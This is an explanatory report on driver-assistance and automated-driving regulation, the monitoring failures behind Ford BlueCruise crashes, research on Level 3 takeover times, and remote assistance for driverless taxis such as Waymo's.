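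The original text of UN Regulation No. 171 left its paragraphs on hands-off driving blank for later amendments to fill. The first series of amendments came into force on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). A UN working party adopted a draft of the second series in January 2026 and sent it to a vote that June. The draft would strengthen driver monitoring. It would also let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A separate proposal from April 2026 would extend hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h to roads that resemble motorways, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026).

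GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) records that Norway's delegate worried the second series would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems, which did not really answer the question. China was then still writing its own Level 2 standard. Its industry ministry had published a draft in September 2025 that would require cars to check both the driver's hands and gaze.

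### What driver monitoring misses

The NTSB's Ford report describes two crashes in which the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive in the final seconds. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, at night in early 2024. In San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph and killed both cars' drivers. Neither Mach-E braked or swerved. In each case, the car in front had just steered around the obstacle.

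The car in San Antonio recorded where its driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Central screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He was probably following navigation directions to a charging station. Ford's five-second timer restarted whenever he looked at the road for at least 0.2 seconds, so it never ran out during this period. Warnings had sounded 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but he was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second one. Altogether, he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

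Euro NCAP, the European body that rates the safety of new cars, requires systems in its top-rated cars to detect this pattern. They must respond when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and a glance at the road must last two seconds to reset the count. They must also warn a driver after a single three-second look away. Regulation No. 171 is weaker on this point because it allows a 200-millisecond glance to count as re-engagement, the same duration as Ford's, although it also tells manufacturers to address repeated short glances away.

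Research on ordinary driving makes a long gap before the first warning hard to justify. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The average risk may be lower in a Level 2 car because it stays in its lane during such a glance, but lane-keeping does little to protect the driver when the car is approaching something it can't detect.

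The camera missed the Philadelphia driver's distraction for a different reason, which was probably that she held her phone in line with the road. An image taken two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward and holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in an identical car and look at a phone held there, and the system recorded every look at the phone as a look through the windscreen. Alcohol had also impaired the driver, cannabis may have worsened the impairment, and she was travelling 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, so better monitoring of her gaze might not have prevented the crash.

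The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation. It asked Ford to make its system detect short distractions that add up, and tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or at the road behind it. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, because the United States has no performance standard for such monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026.

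Drivers also learn how a monitoring system works. The IIHS reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received nearly 3,900 attention reminders. They usually responded within about three seconds, and the number of escalated reminders fell by 64% after the first week. They had learned to respond promptly, but this did not make them more attentive between reminders. They could touch the wheel and go back to what they were doing, much as the San Antonio driver did with his eyes.

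In March 2024, in its first ratings of the safeguards on Level 2 systems, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable. BlueCruise and both of Tesla's systems were rated poor. The tests cover whether a car detects that the driver is looking away or holding a phone, how quickly it escalates its warnings, and whether a driver can cheat. A good rating would not prove that a system prevents crashes.

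### Whether Level 2 systems make driving safer

Tesla has published the boldest claims. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for about every 7 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 1.3 million miles in Teslas driven without it and one for every 670,000 miles for American drivers in general. If these figures are taken at face value, Autopilot would cut crashes by about 80% compared with driving a Tesla without it.

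The main objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose, as an invented example, that every car crashes once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, whether or not the automation is on. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles but only 30% of their manual miles on motorways, there will be one crash per 3.1 million automated miles and one per 1.3 million manual miles. The system would appear to cut the crash rate by 58% even though it had no effect.

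Tesla's own figures show that its cars crashed about half as often as the average car even with Autopilot off, perhaps because they are newer, have emergency braking, or have different owners. Tesla also counts crashes differently from how the national statistics do. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages, and the apparent advantage of Autopilot largely disappeared.

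A better comparison uses similar cars with and without the system. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported such studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that Level 2 systems prevented crashes. The Nissans with the system crashed less often, but this was also true on slower roads, where drivers would rarely have used it. Emergency braking has a strong record of reducing rear-end crashes, and a car can have it without steering itself. Level 2 systems may still prevent some crashes, for example by keeping a tired driver in lane, but this benefit has to outweigh the crashes that inattention causes.

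Official crash reports can't settle the question either. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems, but they can report only those they know about. Ford's cars did not alert the company when their airbags inflated, so it learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data will report more crashes, so a higher count may partly reflect better data collection.

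NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that handles city streets as well as motorways. One investigation, into how FSD performs in fog, sun glare and dust, began in October 2024 after a car using the system struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA upgraded that investigation in March 2026 to cover more than 3.2 million cars. The agency has evidence that the software may fail to detect when its cameras can't see well, or may warn the driver too late, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade means NHTSA has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem. The agency has not yet concluded that FSD has a defect.

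A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It covers 2.9 million vehicles, and NHTSA had 62 complaints by December, as Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Many of the drivers said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. These warnings may help Tesla in court, but the experiments on attention give little reason to think they are enough.

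Further deaths came to light in the autumn of 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described a crash in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more deadly crashes in federal records. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and the published records omit details that could help outsiders judge what the car did and whether its driver had time to respond.

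## How a driver takes over from a Level 3 car

Catching the system's mistakes is the hardest part of supervising a Level 2 car, and the driver of a Level 3 car does not have to do it. The Level 3 driver's main remaining duty is to resume driving after a takeover request. The request may come after half an hour of reading, and the driver may then have about ten seconds to put the book down, make sense of the traffic and steer.

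### What triggers the request

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads an article on a phone. Workers at roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings that the system needs. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for what the car must do next. Countries use it to approve systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. It covers roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself while bringing itself to a stop.

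A motorway exit on the route is a planned event, so the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds covers 361 metres. Braking at 4 m/s², the hardest braking the regulation normally allows for such a stop, takes another 163 metres, so the request has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. With gentler braking, at 2 m/s², the distance grows to 687 metres.

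Roadworks are usually an unplanned event, as are bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects such an event. If it detects roadworks from 200 metres away, it will reach them in 5.5 seconds at the system's top speed, so the driver may not have ten seconds before the hazard. The car has to slow down to give the driver more time. Regulation No. 157 requires it to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which the system operates. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary and may swerve.

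The Level 3 driver has to get the car past the roadworks, while the system remains responsible for not hitting them. This is a large improvement on the Ford cruise control that ignored stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

The takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. Any film playing on the car's screen must stop at once, but the car cannot stop what is playing on the driver's phone.

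### From the phone to the steering wheel

When the car asks the driver to take over, the driver has to notice the request, work out what is happening, choose a response, move their hands and feet to the controls, and act. Researchers record when the driver's eyes leave the phone, when they reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first steers or brakes. Takeover time is normally measured from the request to that first steering or braking. Many experiments count only a steering movement of more than 2° or a press of more than 10% on the brake pedal, to exclude accidental nudges, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025).

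Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet into position varied little between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time needed to understand the scene varies much more. A driver on an empty road may need only to see the cones and slow down, but in heavy traffic the same driver has to find a gap, check the mirrors and judge the speed of a lorry behind.

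The car also needs a way to tell that the driver has taken over. During a takeover request, putting a hand on the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also override the system by steering firmly enough or by braking. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering. Otherwise, a driver who hit the brake in surprise could leave the car at motorway speed with nobody steering it.

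Regulation No. 157 also addresses mode confusion. When the Level 3 system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to a Level 2 mode that continues to steer or control speed. It may reduce its steering help gradually so that the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking stays on. A driver who has just taken over can therefore assume that they are now doing the driving.

### If the driver does not respond

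A driver may have fallen asleep or had a heart attack, or may simply want to finish a message. The car then goes through a fixed sequence, ending in what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. These are the steps for a car that stays at 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins and then brakes at 4 m/s²:

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Signals the driver and keeps driving | 0 metres |
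| By 4 seconds | Strengthens the signal and adds vibration | 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts to stop | 361 metres |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 metres |

The car may slow down before the ten seconds are up, which shortens these distances. After a severe fault, such as brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. The driver can take over at any point until the car stops.

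The car must stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. This may be an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the lane the car is already in. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that the two Ford Mach-Es hit in 2024. Its hazard lights help, but another driver relying on a Level 2 system may not be looking. Being able to change lanes is therefore an important safeguard at high speed, though heavy traffic or a sensor fault could still prevent the car from reaching the shoulder.

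After the stop, the system switches off, and the car stays still until someone drives it. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the car. This rule makes it inconvenient to ignore requests to take over and let the manoeuvre stop the car instead.

The car also checks throughout the trip that the driver is available to respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also find at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver and issues the request after at most 15 seconds. In the slowest permitted case, a driver who passed out just after the last signs of availability would travel for 55 seconds, about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car began to stop. This delay would be intolerable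 at Level 2, but a Level 3 system is still monitoring the road and can brake for the car ahead.

Unlike driver monitoring at Level 2, these checks are meant only to confirm that the driver is in the seat and awake enough to respond, so a driver reading a novel passes them.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two broader texts on automated driving, which UN News described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A matching Global Technical Regulation is for countries in a separate agreement, including the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles. Both texts cover cars whether or not they need a fallback user.

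Neither vote immediately changed what a driver may do. The depositary notice from the United Nations (2026) still describes No. 185 as a draft. It gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Each country has to put the global version through its own rule-making process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, and a country that can't adopt it has to give the reason in writing.

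*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two types of feature in the new framework. ADSF-1 features need a fallback user to resume control when requested, and ADSF-2 features work without one. Before an ADSF-1 feature transfers control, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready. If the fallback user is unavailable or doesn't respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state much like the minimal risk condition in SAE International's scheme.

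Where the person is looking is part of that readiness. An April 2026 proposal for guidance to accompany the text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), defines the area relevant to driving as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The person might need to look at only one of these zones or at several, depending on the feature and the traffic. The proposal seems sensible, since a driver who glances only at the windscreen learns little about the lane they are about to enter. It counts the instrument display as relevant, which the Level 2 rules do not.

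SAE International also proposed clarifying the draft guidance, some of which had implied that features with a person to fall back on could meet a different standard for stopping than features without one. Under the proposed wording, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), both types would have to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain.

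Regulation No. 157 states many of its requirements in seconds and metres per second squared. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting of No. 185 says in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) that it relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a separate amendment that would exempt a lane-keeping system from No. 157 once it had approval under No. 185. Carmakers that choose this route will have to argue that people can take over from their particular system, so the evidence on how people do it becomes more important.

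National laws give the driver similar duties. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary on NewlyPossible.org, notes that a Swiss driver using an approved motorway system need not monitor the road continuously but must stay ready to resume driving. South Korean law requires the driver to respond promptly to a takeover request.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments, contains the largest body of evidence on takeover time. It covers 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds.

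Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment near the fast end, participants braked for a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment at the slow end, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and participants took over after 19.8 seconds. That result does not show that drivers need 20 seconds to take the wheel, because the countdown gave them time to wait.

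Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways to work out what makes takeovers faster or slower. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause because everything else stays the same. They looked for correlations across all the experiments. Finally, they combined both kinds of evidence in one statistical model. Where all three methods agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the quirks of a few laboratories.

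All three found that drivers took over faster in more urgent situations. A driver who sees a stationary car ahead has an obvious reason to act, but one who hears a chime on an empty road may finish what they are doing first. Drivers also responded faster when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or there was no request. A driver looking at their lap can easily miss a signal on the dashboard.

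Drivers took over more slowly when they had been using a handheld device or doing any task that occupied their eyes. These effects often occur together but have different causes. Someone watching a film on a mounted screen has to look up, while someone holding a phone also has to put it somewhere before taking the wheel with both hands. At 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres for each second the driver spends looking for a place to put it. Carmakers therefore have a good reason to offer films and messages on the built-in screen, which leaves the driver's hands free and which the car can switch off.

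Drivers took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the same experiment. This suggests that training could help, but also that averages from repeated trials may underestimate how long real drivers take. The owner of a Level 3 car could go weeks between takeover requests, and a driver's first request might come in a rental car they have never driven before.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Older drivers were slower in some experiments, but others found no difference. Older people who volunteer for a driving simulator may be fitter than average for their age, so a carmaker should be careful about treating these results as proof that age doesn't matter.

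### What simulators leave out

Nearly all of the 129 experiments took place in driving simulators. Participants may take over more slowly because they are in no danger, but they may also take over faster because they know the study is about automated driving and expect something to happen soon. It is hard to say which effect is larger. A typical experiment had about 20 participants and was much shorter than the time an owner would spend with the car.

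Many experiments also test a harsher handover than a Level 3 driver should face. In six experiments that an earlier analysis pooled, two crashed vehicles always blocked the driver's lane and the driver had to avoid them. A car that complied with Regulation No. 157 would have to stop for those vehicles itself. The urgency probably shortens the takeover times too.

Takeover times recorded on real roads are shorter, but they come from test drivers whose job was to watch the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These times show how quickly an alert professional can intervene, but they are weak evidence of how quickly someone reading an article could.

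*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) comes closer to Level 3. Thirty people rode on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself but was driven by a hidden person. After a takeover request, participants tended to look at the instrument panel before settling on the road ahead. Their attention to the road took more than 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving. Measuring only the time until they first touched the controls would miss both effects.

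### Why a longer time budget lengthens takeover time

One might expect a driver's takeover time to be a fixed quantity, like reaction time, that the designer can measure and then allow for. It isn't, because drivers take longer when they have longer. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, gives average takeover times for the most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left over |
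|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

A driver with three seconds has to act on whatever they see first, while one with seven can check the mirrors, compare braking with changing lane, and wait for a gap. Takeover time runs until the driver steers or brakes, so it includes this checking and deciding. Drivers may also spend some of the extra time finishing a message. Average takeover times don't show how much of the delay comes from care and how much from reluctance, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

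A short time budget lowers the average takeover time among drivers who succeed, partly because it cuts off the slow responses. If a simulated crash happens after three seconds, nobody can record a successful takeover at five.

Liang and colleagues therefore suggest looking at the "takeover buffer", the time left in the budget after the driver has taken control. In the table, the buffer roughly doubles when the time budget increases from three to seven seconds, even though drivers take over more slowly. It is negative when the driver needs more time than the car allows.

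Giving drivers a very long time to take over also has drawbacks. Studies in one review found that extra time improved safety little once drivers had enough, and a request that comes well before any visible problem can look like a false alarm. A driver who looks up, sees an open road and returns to the phone may be worse off when roadworks appear. Earlier reviews differed on how much time is enough. One concluded that anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, while another concluded that ten seconds was adequate, but that this depends on the driver and the traffic.

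### The slowest drivers

A car that gave drivers only the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would give roughly half of them too little time. Takeover times are also skewed to the right, with most people responding fairly quickly but a few taking far longer. Researchers often describe data like this with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve.

Assume, for illustration, that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The distribution then has these parameters:

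σ² = ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln(3) − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

The probability that a driver takes longer than *t* seconds is:

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. About 9% of drivers would take longer than 5 seconds and about 0.3% longer than 10.

Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with slower averages also had more variation between drivers. Suppose, for example, that holding a phone raised the mean to 4 seconds and the standard deviation to 2. I invented these numbers to keep the mean and standard deviation in proportion.

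| Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h | Too slow, mean 3 seconds | Too slow, mean 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 181 metres | 9% | 24% |
| 7 seconds | 253 metres | 2% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 361 metres | 0.3% | 1.5% |

When drivers take one second longer on average to respond to a takeover request, they are more than five times as likely to miss a ten-second deadline. In a fleet that issued 100,000 requests a day, late responses would rise from about 270 to about 1,500, and each would end with a car trying to stop on a motorway.

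The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean of 3 seconds and standard deviation of 1.5 also puts about 9% of drivers beyond 5 seconds, but only about one in 650,000 beyond 10 seconds. An experiment with 20 people is too small to distinguish the two curves. Real data probably have an even heavier tail than the log-normal, since some drivers will be asleep rather than just slow to look up from reading. Most published averages are therefore of limited use for the cases that matter most, and the car needs a safe way to stop however much time it gives the driver.

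### Taking over quickly and taking over well

Two drivers might receive the same request before the roadworks. One drops the phone, grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane without looking. The other spends five seconds checking the mirrors, then slows gently and merges behind a van. The first driver has the better takeover time, although the second took over more safely.

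Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by measures such as how hard the driver brakes, how much the car weaves, how close it comes to other vehicles and whether the driver checks the mirrors. Some also ask drivers how safe or stressed they felt. Liang and colleagues say that studies usually measure either the car's movements or the driver's experience, rarely both, which makes their results hard to compare. They report that very short time budgets generally produce fast but poor takeovers, with drivers braking or steering too sharply, while somewhat longer ones produce steadier driving and fewer crashes.

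Driving quality can also stay poor for some time after the driver takes control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after a period of automation. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in 35 seconds. If the roadworks begin 300 metres after the takeover, the driver will enter a narrow lane beside a concrete barrier while still readjusting to steering.

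A takeover request may give the driver enough time to steer, but not enough to steer well. The car can make this easier by slowing down during the request, which Regulation No. 157 permits. It should also avoid starting a lane change that it can't finish before a planned request, so that the driver doesn't have to take over between two lanes.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. It worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and the company later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, which had a 60 km/h limit. According to newmoney, both companies have since paused Level 3 development.

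China is moving in the other direction, though mostly through trials. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved Level 3 cars from Changan for certain roads in Chongqing, at up to 50 km/h, and from BAIC's Arcfox brand for certain roads in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h. Under the national pilot scheme, the carmaker applies together with an organisation that will run the cars, so approval does not mean the public can buy them. Stelato's tests at up to 120 km/h are more ambitious, because at that speed the car travels twice as far during a ten-second takeover request as it would at 60 km/h.

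Level 3 makes most sense in slow traffic. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and can then stop in 35 metres, braking at 4 m/s². The vehicles behind it are also moving slowly, so stopping in the lane is more likely to annoy people than to injure them. Drivers also get back some of their time during the dullest part of the trip, because they don't have to watch a machine that almost never fails.

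Level 3 has also been hard to sell because it needs slow traffic. Buyers pay for expensive sensors and backup systems that they can use only in a traffic jam on a suitable motorway. Raising the system's maximum speed makes it more useful, but the car must then detect hazards from further away, change lanes in an emergency and stop safely without help. A car that can do all this reliably is close to Level 4 and may no longer need a fallback user.

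One reason to have the driver take over is to keep the trip going. A car that stopped at every set of roadworks would be safe but impractical, and if the driver can steer through them, the carmaker doesn't have to automate every unusual layout. This is a good argument for planned or slow handovers, when the driver has time to look around, but a poor one for relying on the driver in an emergency.

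Some companies rejected the idea of a handover early on. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had given up on such systems after filming test users who napped, put on make-up and played with their phones at up to 56 mph. Those users were supposed to be watching the road, so the videos are stronger evidence against Level 2 than against Level 3, which permits putting on make-up and using a phone. But a Level 3 driver must be awake to take over, and one with nothing to do on a long motorway trip may well fall asleep.

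Too few people have driven Level 3 cars for crash statistics to show whether they are safer than Level 2 or manual driving. Experiments make a fairly strong case for Level 3 in traffic jams and a much weaker one at 130 km/h, where even a driver who takes over promptly may need another kilometre to settle back into driving.

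## How remote staff help cars without drivers

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over. When its software can't interpret a scene, the car can send a question to someone in an office, but it has to stay safe until the answer arrives. A slow answer should therefore delay the car rather than cause a crash, which makes the remote worker's job easier than taking over a Level 3 car at 130 km/h. The job becomes much harder when many cars need help at once.

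Much of the public detail about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. All seven had replied by the end of March. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the staff who help Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers advising human truckers. Waymo (2026), in *Advice, not control*, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's staff see a car only when it sends a request.

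### One request, step by step

Suppose a Motional taxi reaches a hotel entrance where temporary barriers block the usual lane. The car detects the unusual layout, stops, and asks for help, sending its own plan with the request. An agent in Las Vegas looks through the car's outside cameras and either approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row. The car checks its surroundings again before moving and stays stopped if something is in the way. If the agent can't solve the problem, Motional may send someone to the car, according to its letter to Markey.

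At Waymo, software passes each request to a free agent who is certified for that type of question. Some agents only have to say whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, while others have to draw a path around an obstacle. Waymo says the answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, including the agent's thinking time. Its cars also send requests when they could proceed confidently without help, and they resolve most questions themselves before anyone answers. A separate team in the United States deals with crashes, police officers and tow trucks.

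The agent has not followed the trip, so must understand the scene from scratch, much like a Level 3 driver looking up from a book. Unlike that driver, the agent is at work and awake, and the car is usually stopped or moving slowly.

All seven companies say their cars can reject bad advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This protection is convincing when the advice is a path, because the car's sensors can detect whatever is in the way. It is weaker when the advice is about what something means, because the car requests that advice when its software is unsure and so has little basis for overruling the answer.

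### The school bus in Austin

The Waymo taxi that passed a school bus in Austin had sent a remote assistant a question of this kind and received a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty taxi was approaching from the opposite direction, in clear weather, and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars had driven past the bus by the time the taxi sent its question, and a fourth went by before the assistant answered. When the taxi drove on, the car behind it followed.

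The software had therefore responded correctly until it received the agent's advice. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the cause, because the bus had already stopped with its lights flashing when the taxi sent its question. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the image or pressed the wrong button.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff use this case to challenge the claim that cars ignore dangerous advice. They are right that the car did not catch the error. As part of a wider complaint about Waymo's overseas staff, they also ask whether the agent held an American driving licence, but this agent was working in Novi, Michigan.

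Waymo says that its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week and that none of these violations caused a collision. It also says that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo's cars had committed at least two dozen there by January. These totals don't show who is safer, because human drivers in Austin meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter.

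The NTSB later began investigating another Waymo that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028. The software fix that NHTSA is reviewing might reduce questions about school buses, but it won't stop a remote agent from answering one wrongly.

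### Advice, remote driving and delay

A slow connection matters far more to a remote driver, who steers and brakes over it, than to a remote assistant, who only advises the car.

A taxi at 30 mph moves about two metres in the 150 milliseconds an image takes to reach a remote driver, and another two metres while the braking command travels back. It moves further while the driver reacts. With remote assistance, the car brakes on its own. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

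Markey's staff collected these figures for the one-way delay between car and staff:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back | Not published |
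| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that told Markey its staff may drive a car remotely in service. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph if the automated system grants access. If the signal's round trip took 300 milliseconds, a car at 10 mph would move 1.3 metres in that time. The speed limit makes the practice much safer, but it is hard to say how safe because Tesla refuses to publish its signal delays.

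Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that comes close, for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Remote advice has limits at high speed. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A remote worker could often help with an odd arrangement of cones, but even a quick answer might take five seconds, and a car at 65 mph covers 145 metres in that time. The car has to slow down or stop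 first, and a freeway has few good places to do so.

### The dispute over Waymo's staff

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time in February 2026. Roughly half of its agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. None of the other six companies uses staff abroad.

Markey calls this a needless risk. His office argues that greater distance makes delays more likely, that foreign laws may apply to the data, and that agents with only a Philippine driving licence have not passed a test on American road rules. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more than distance, since its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. It says it trains its Philippine agents on local American road rules and recertifies all agents every six months. Only staff in the United States handle the most complex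 tasks.

The connection delay is the weakest of Markey's complaints. Waymo's overseas connections are slower, as his office points out, but an extra 100 milliseconds each way adds only a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. Any harm from outdated images is more likely to come from the time the agent spends looking and thinking.

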